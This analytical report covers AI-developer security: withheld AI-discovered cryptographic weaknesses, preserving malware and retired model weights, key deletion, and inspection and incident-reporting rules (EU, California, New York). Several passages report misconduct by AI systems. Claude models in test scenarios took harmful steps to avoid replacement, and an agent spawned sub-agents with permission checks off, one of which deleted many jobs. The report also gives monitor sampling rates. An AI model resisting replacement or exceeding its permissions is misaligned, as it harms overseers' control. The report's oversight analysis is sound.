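The secrecy didn't prevent informed guesses. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic, were at risk. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other clues. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, a common elliptic curve, was "broken", a word cryptographers use even for attacks that are far from practical. Filippo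 Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, reached a similar conclusion from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. All this points to elliptic curves, but neither the government nor the companies have confirmed it.

Much of the public alarm had instead begun with Anthropic's papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. Anthropic published them on 30 November, and outside cryptographers found no practical threat in them. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces how rumours had spread for days before the papers came out. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, argued that people should have waited for an orderly disclosure. Waiting worked well for the lattice papers because experts could read them and publish an assessment the same day. It is harder to ask people to wait for details that may not come for years.

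The case for withholding the attacks is strong. A software maker can often patch a program within weeks, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing browsers, bank cards, routers and industrial equipment from thousands of companies. If the companies withholding the attacks published them now, attackers could use them long before most of these changes were finished.

Soghoian objects mainly to the lack of information about which systems are affected. Without it, organisations can't decide what to upgrade first, and a rushed upgrade can take important systems down. He also understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so nobody independent can confirm the official assessment. He thinks the VEP favours secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses,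 but only people with access to classified information could say whether it did.

The companies defend their research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. This is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it gives little support to hiding the results, since others can only learn from a test if they know what it found.

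Withholding may also gain less time than the companies hope. Two of them separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and they acknowledge that other countries have laboratories too. The two may have found different weaknesses, but a third developer with a comparable model could plausibly repeat either discovery. A reasonable compromise would be to name the affected algorithms now and keep the methods secret until a published date. Attackers could use the names to decide where to look, but they can already learn much of that from Prince's warning and the NSA's guidance.

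Until then, the unpublished methods are hazardous material in the companies' archives. CBS News noted that thieves might steal them from the laboratories. The methods are probably short enough to be smuggled out despite a limit on outgoing data, and both companies' security was reportedly no better than SL3. Upgrading encryption also can't protect messages that foreign intelligence agencies have already recorded and may one day be able to decrypt.

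### Old viruses in libraries and museums

Other archives keep dangerous code because it is part of history. When a library receives a dead novelist's hard drive, staff normally scan it and remove any viruses. In *More Than Digital Dirt* (2016), a thesis at New York University, Jonathan Farbowitz argued that libraries, archives and museums should preserve malware rather than treat it only as contamination. An infection can show what using a computer was like at the time, and sometimes who exchanged files with whom.

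A library can keep an exact, encrypted copy of the infected drive and give readers a cleaned one. Storing both copies costs little, but the library needs rules on who may open the infected copy. Many libraries have no staff who could run it safely, so they may do better to leave it with a university or antivirus laboratory that has such staff.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, opened its Malware Museum in 2016 with viruses from the 1980s and 1990s that Mikko Hyppönen, a Finnish security researcher, had collected. The curators have removed the destructive parts, and visitors run the viruses in a web browser, inside a program that imitates an old PC. For example, visitors can play Casino, which originally made its victims gamble for the contents of their disks, without losing anything.

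Disarming a virus works well for exhibits because most visitors want to see what it did on the screen. A historian who wants to know how it spread or avoided detection needs the original. An archive that destroys the original after making a safe version loses this evidence. Keeping both versions leaves the hazard in place, but for most MS-DOS viruses it is now so small that this is clearly the better choice.

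### Retired AI models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers future models that see significant use inside the company. Anthropic will still retire old models from public use.

Anthropic gave several reasons for promising to preserve model weights. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful steps to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hoped the promise would make this less likely. It also thought that models might have morally relevant preferences. The research benefit is the easiest to defend, because without the original weights nobody could check whether an old model had a dangerous ability that its developer's tests missed.

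Storing a few terabytes is cheap, but an archive must protect the files for as long as it keeps them. For illustration, if an archive has a 1% chance each year of losing control of a model, and the years are independent, the chance of losing control at least once is about 18% over 20 years and 39% over 50.

A developer can reduce the yearly risk of theft after retiring a model, because the model no longer has to be on connected machines in several data centres to serve the public. It can be stored encrypted on disconnected drives in two or three vaults, and researchers who want to study it could apply for a session in an isolated room. The developer still has to replace drives before they fail and keep software that can run the model, and each transfer to new equipment gives someone another chance to copy it.

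Anthropic's commitment doesn't settle what happens to the weights if the company fails. They would be among its most valuable assets, and a bankruptcy court might have to consider selling them to pay creditors. A buyer might lack the staff or money to protect them. Developers could prepare by arranging for a government laboratory or another custodian to take over the weights, or by specifying the conditions under which they must be destroyed.

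### Deleting the key

Deleting a large file usually removes only the computer's record of where it is. Copies may also remain on backup tapes, on failed drives sent for repair, and in parts of a solid-state drive that the computer can't overwrite directly. If the copies are encrypted, an archive can avoid much of the work of erasing them by destroying the encryption key instead, a method that NIST calls cryptographic erase.

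An archive that may later need to destroy a file has to prepare before storing it. It encrypts the file with a random key and keeps that key only in a hardware security module. In 2024 the NSA gave similar advice about storing model weights and their keys, according to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024). To destroy the file, the archive erases the key from the module and from any other modules that hold backups. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable at once, wherever it is.

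Guessing the key isn't realistic. A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine testing a trillion trillion every second would need about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years to try them all.

This protection fails if someone kept another copy of the key. The December 2026 findings suggest that it could also fail because of how the key was sent. Organisations often send the key for a large file over a connection protected by RSA or elliptic curves. If those methods turn out to be weak, a spy who recorded the connection years ago might recover the key after the archive has erased it, and could then decrypt any copy of the file they had taken. Archives that plan to rely on key deletion therefore have good reason to change their method of sending keys soon.

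Erasing a key also has no effect on copies that were never encrypted with it. A model's weights may survive in a checkpoint, a compressed version or the memory of a machine that is still running them. A hardware module can produce a signed record that it erased a particular key, but no device can certify that nobody has another copy of the weights. The host of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 eventually withdrew it after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

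In July 2013 British officials insisted that The Guardian destroy the computers on which it kept documents from Edward Snowden. Editors destroyed the hard drives with angle grinders and drills in the newspaper's basement while two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, watched. The newspaper had already told the officials that there were other copies abroad, and it kept reporting from those.

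## Inspection, incident reporting and enforcement

Outsiders usually know an archive's protections only from what its owner tells them, and owners can be wrong about their own security. After the Snowden leak, the NSA thought it had nearly finished its reforms until auditors visited and found unlocked server racks. Outsiders need an independent inspector to examine an archive before they can trust it. They also need to hear about failures between inspections, which owners have good reason to hide unless they would suffer more for hiding them than for reporting them.

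### Security rules in other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared the security rules that private companies must follow in several US industries. They count seven sets of rules in their text but list eight in one table, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other sensitive defence contracts, cloud services for the government, health records and payment cards. A second table leaves out the cloud programme, which may explain the difference.

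Every set of rules depended on an organisation with enough authority and staff to run it, clear requirements, someone to verify that companies met them, and someone able to enforce them. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

For years, the electricity industry had no authority to enforce its own standards, and some companies didn't fully follow them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The health department lacks the staff to enforce its rules on patient records, which cover more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 it cut its investigators by 30%, to 60 at one point, which left each with about 17,000 organisations.

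Security requirements can specify a measure to take or a result to achieve. A rule that every chemical site needs a fence is easy to check but makes little sense for a laboratory on a university campus, where locks on one building would do more good. For an AI company, a required measure might be keeping encryption keys in a hardware module, and a required result might be detecting a theft before the weights have been fully copied. An inspector could check the hardware module in an afternoon, but checking the result would mean having someone attempt the theft. Companies that only have to meet a list of measures may also stop thinking about security once they have completed the list.

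The clearest evidence in the comparison shows the weakness of letting organisations assess their own security. The Department of Defense let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until auditors examined a sample in 2019. The auditors found that some contractors had no multifactor login and others managed software flaws poorly. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win work. The health department also found unexpected shortcomings when it began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves.

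Independent checks can fail too. Shops and banks that handle payment cards have their networks scanned for known flaws, but researchers found that some scanners missed these flaws, so some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

Regulators usually give a company a deadline to correct a problem, and reserve fines or the loss of a licence for serious or repeated violations. Publicity can also hurt a company. The health department lists every breach that affects more than 500 people on a public website nicknamed the "wall of shame".

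In 2023 Congress let the law behind the security rules for chemical plants expire. The government can no longer enforce the rules, and the terrorism watchlist checks on chemical workers stopped too. Even before that, the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than ten years. A similar law for AI companies should not have an expiry date that ends its protections if legislators do nothing.

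Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which rules produce the best security, because regulated companies publish too little about how secure they are. This secrecy hides weak points from thieves, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the rules work. The comparison does show that companies neglect requirements nobody checks, but a company could meet every requirement and still be easy to steal from.

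### Four options for AI companies

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to draw up four ways to govern the security of AI developers. The table shows their ratings, with the last column reworded to show the burden on companies.

| Option | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new law covers every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
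| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet standards to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies form a group that certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures and share information with the government | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first option, a developer would register each model trained with more than a set amount of computation and submit a security plan. Inspectors would visit, government hackers would try to break in, and the regulator could suspend the company's operations. The law would protect employees who reported violations.

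The second option borrows from the cloud programme. A developer could avoid the rules by not selling to the government, and strict requirements would make this more likely. The cloud programme has also been slow to approve providers, so some agencies used uncertified services.

An industry group has more technical knowledge than a new agency would, and companies may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. The payment card industry created its own standards because one careless shop could expose everyone's customers to fraud. AI companies have less reason to police one another, because if a spy steals a competitor's model, the competitor loses most of its advantage and the public bears much of the risk.

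These ratings are informed judgements, because nobody has tried any of the options on AI developers. Mitch and colleagues leave policymakers to choose based on how dangerous they think the models could become. The paper's view is that government standards may be justified if stolen weights could cause a catastrophe, and that milder options make more sense if the danger is modest.

A threshold based on training computation would exempt nearly every company from government standards, which would answer much of the usual objection that small companies can't afford them. Inspection would also be practical because there are few leading developers. A team of 60 could spend months at each company instead of being responsible for 17,000. Keeping the standards current would be harder, as the neglected guidance for chemical plants shows.

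### Inspections of select agent laboratories

The select agent programme has all four elements. Its inspectors may arrive without notice, examine any registered site and copy its records. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, of which CDC did 119, APHIS did 24 and the two did 53 jointly (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). The government also denied 18 people access to select agents that year, according to the programme's annual report.

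The programme aims to send laboratories its final report within 30 business days so that they can correct any problems. In 2025 it issued 164 final reports, 88% of them on time, and took 19 business days on average. That is quick for a problem such as poor freezer records but much too slow for an open network port, which an attacker could find the same night. An inspector of AI companies would need to report such a weakness immediately and privately.

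Between inspections, the programme relies on laboratories to report their own failures. A laboratory must notify CDC or APHIS immediately if it discovers a theft, loss or release, and send a full report within seven days. It must report a loss even if someone later finds the missing vial. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that the government must tell Congress each year how many reports it received.

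In 2018 it received eight reports of losses, 193 of releases and none of thefts, according to records published by the campaign group Judicial Watch. A "release" includes a worker's exposure to an agent, so most releases are far less dramatic than an agent escaping from the building. The FBI found no sign of a crime in any of the eight losses.

Registered laboratories reported only 66 of the 193 releases, and unregistered organisations reported the other 127. A rule that covered only registered sites would have missed about two-thirds of the reports. Many hospital laboratories are unregistered but may handle a dangerous microbe in a patient's sample before they know what it is. A rule that covered only AI developers could leave a similar gap, since a contractor or cloud provider may notice the theft of a model before the developer does.

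A high number of reports doesn't necessarily mean poor safety. A laboratory with no reports may be careful, or it may be failing to look for incidents. Regulators therefore have to punish concealment more severely than accidents, or laboratories will be better off hiding incidents than reporting them.

In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, while cleaning equipment, and the university didn't report it. A campaign group discovered the case through a records request. In 2007, the CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. The suspension probably hurt more than the fine, because it stopped the research of people who had done nothing wrong. It also gave other universities a strong reason to report such cases.

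Someone who knowingly possesses a select agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years. The law also sets civil penalties for each violation of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustments for inflation. A leading AI company could easily pay such fines, so losing permission to run its best model would be a much stronger penalty.

### Live anthrax at the CDC

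The CDC, which inspects other laboratories, had its own accident in June 2014. Scientists in one of its high-containment laboratories in Atlanta wanted to send anthrax extracts to colleagues whose laboratories weren't equipped for live spores. They treated the bacteria with a chemical and spread some on plates to see whether anything would grow. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so they sent the extracts out.

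The plates should have been destroyed at that point, but the door of the sterilising machine was stuck, so a scientist put them back in the incubator. About a week later someone noticed bacteria growing. Dozens of employees may have been exposed to live anthrax. Many took antibiotics, and none fell ill.

CDC's own review found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work and had not shown that its method killed the spores. CDC discovered the error because of a stuck door and might otherwise never have known about it. APHIS later inspected CDC and found other problems, including anthrax in an unlocked refrigerator in a corridor open to anyone in the building.

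Inspectors are good at finding an unlocked refrigerator but less likely to notice that a scientific procedure doesn't work, because the paperwork and results may look fine. They missed the Army's live anthrax shipments from Dugway for about a decade. New rules in 2017 required laboratories to test their methods for killing an agent, certify each batch and review the procedure every year.

In a security inspection, a company can show the inspector its genuine egress limit, approval records and network diagram without showing that a thief couldn't get the weights out. The inspector would learn more by asking a skilled team to try to remove a large dummy file and seeing how far the team got.

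### Legal duties on AI developers

By December 2026 the European Union and California had binding rules on both weight security and incident reporting, and New York's were about to take effect. None of these rules requires the sort of inspection that select agent laboratories undergo.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission published a code of practice with the details in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the law.

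Under the code, a company states which attackers its security should stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code lists measures for unreleased weights, such as a register of every device and location that holds them, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and strong encryption. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objective. The code doesn't set one of RAND's levels as the minimum. A company needn't protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

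Under the code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying itself outside the company's systems. The deadline is two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

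These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. They choose the measures themselves. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation if they fail to follow their own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by committing to less.

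The reporting rule in California's SB 53 has a serious gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition covers theft of weights or unauthorised access to them only if it causes death or injury. If a spy copied a leading model and kept it for years without harming anyone, the developer might not have to report it. The select agent rules are much better, because a laboratory must report a missing vial even if no one has fallen ill. California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which may bring some thefts to light.

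New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

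The federal government has chosen a voluntary accord on advanced AI, which companies can ignore without breaking the law. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

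| Rule | Duty to protect weights | Deadline for incident reports | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate protection, with measures listed in the code | Five days for stolen weights | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | 15 days, but for stolen weights only if someone is hurt | In force since January 2026 |
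| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No legal deadline | Signed, but voluntary |

The EU's rules come closest to the government standards that Mitch and colleagues describe. California and New York rely mostly on publicity and on holding companies to their own promises. The accord's outside auditors could add something both state laws lack, but only if they can examine the security of the weights and publish an unfavourable result. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays, and who reports only to its board, would give the public little reason for confidence.

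### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic publishes more about its weaknesses than the law requires. Its second Risk Report, from August 2026, has an appendix on weight security, which ai.rud.is summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. As in 2025, they are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, and Anthropic thinks no leading AI developer can stop these attackers yet.

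The appendix lists ten controls. Anthropic had described some of them in 2025, including limits on outbound network traffic and approval by a second person. Others include separate sections of the network, hardware security keys, and a requirement that people with powerful cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour. The company attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version, which doesn't identify the six.

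This makes the list hard to judge. A caveat on the egress limits might mean that they don't yet cover one small office, or that they don't cover the main cluster. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish its weak points, but it could show the full text to a vetted reviewer who would publish a conclusion without the details.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed the section on automating AI research in Anthropic's February report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave it a version that included five passages withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions. The review didn't cover weight security. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's oversight trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

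Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. As the company gets better at vetting customers and stopping competitors from training imitations on its models' answers, those it shuts out may also have more reason to steal the weights.

The incidents in the August report are probably the best argument for outside inspection. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic did not apply the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests to any traffic from the companies that supply its human feedback. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the log of what they would have flagged, so nothing in the records looked wrong.

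Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but the fault had lasted eleven months. An inspector could have found it in minutes by sending one prohibited test question through a vendor's account, while a reviewer who only read the policy and checked the log would have missed it.

In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. If that agent had copied a file instead, everything would have kept running and perhaps nobody would have looked.

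Anthropic uses automated monitors on its internal traffic, but one of them examines only 0.2% of the traffic in some categories. If it picks exchanges at random, it has about an 18% chance of sampling any part of an incident that spans 100 exchanges, and about a 63% chance for one that spans 500. Anthropic checks traffic from common coding agents much more often. It also let a METR employee attack the monitoring for three weeks, which exposed several new weaknesses, and has since fixed some of them.

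Outsiders have alerted Anthropic to some of its most important security incidents. A tip in April revealed that contractors had obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was probably the intrusion that Bloomberg reported. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

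Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests took longer to find. The first incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. Anthropic began checking its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Casar's office argues that Anthropic's systems might never have caught the incidents. This can't be proven, but the timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find a similar problem. A regulator who received every company's reports could routinely pass on such warnings before they were made public.

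### The December 2026 security assessments

The *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. The coverage does not identify who carried out the assessments or explain how, and it does not suggest that anyone has stolen a model. According to newmoney, the assessments concern the strength of the defences.

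Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). She thought that stopping a state like China would require isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, all of which could slow the companies' research. She also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies.

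Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together. OpenAI said that security was a priority and that it used several layers of protection, including AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Neither company disputes the level in its reported reply.

The claim about Anthropic doesn't depend much on the unnamed sources. Anthropic conceded a gap in its defences against insiders in its August report, so a reader of that report would expect a level at or just below SL3. OpenAI's level is less certain, since the public evidence for it is mostly Rosen's judgement and the two anonymous accounts.

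Anne Neuberger, who formerly led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the newspaper that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Existing law only partly requires this. The EU's code requires protection against insiders but doesn't specify how skilled those insiders might be, so Anthropic may comply despite the gap it admits. California can enforce the promises in Anthropic's framework, but can't require the company to promise protection against nation-states.

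In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems so they could assess what the models can do and how well the safety measures work, Daily Sabah reported.

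Evaluators who are good at testing a model's abilities may know little about stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. To check the weights' security, they would need colleagues with experience of breaking into well-defended networks, and the company's permission to try breaking into its network. They would also have to pass the same vetting as the company's staff, because anyone who learns where the defences are weakest becomes a target too.
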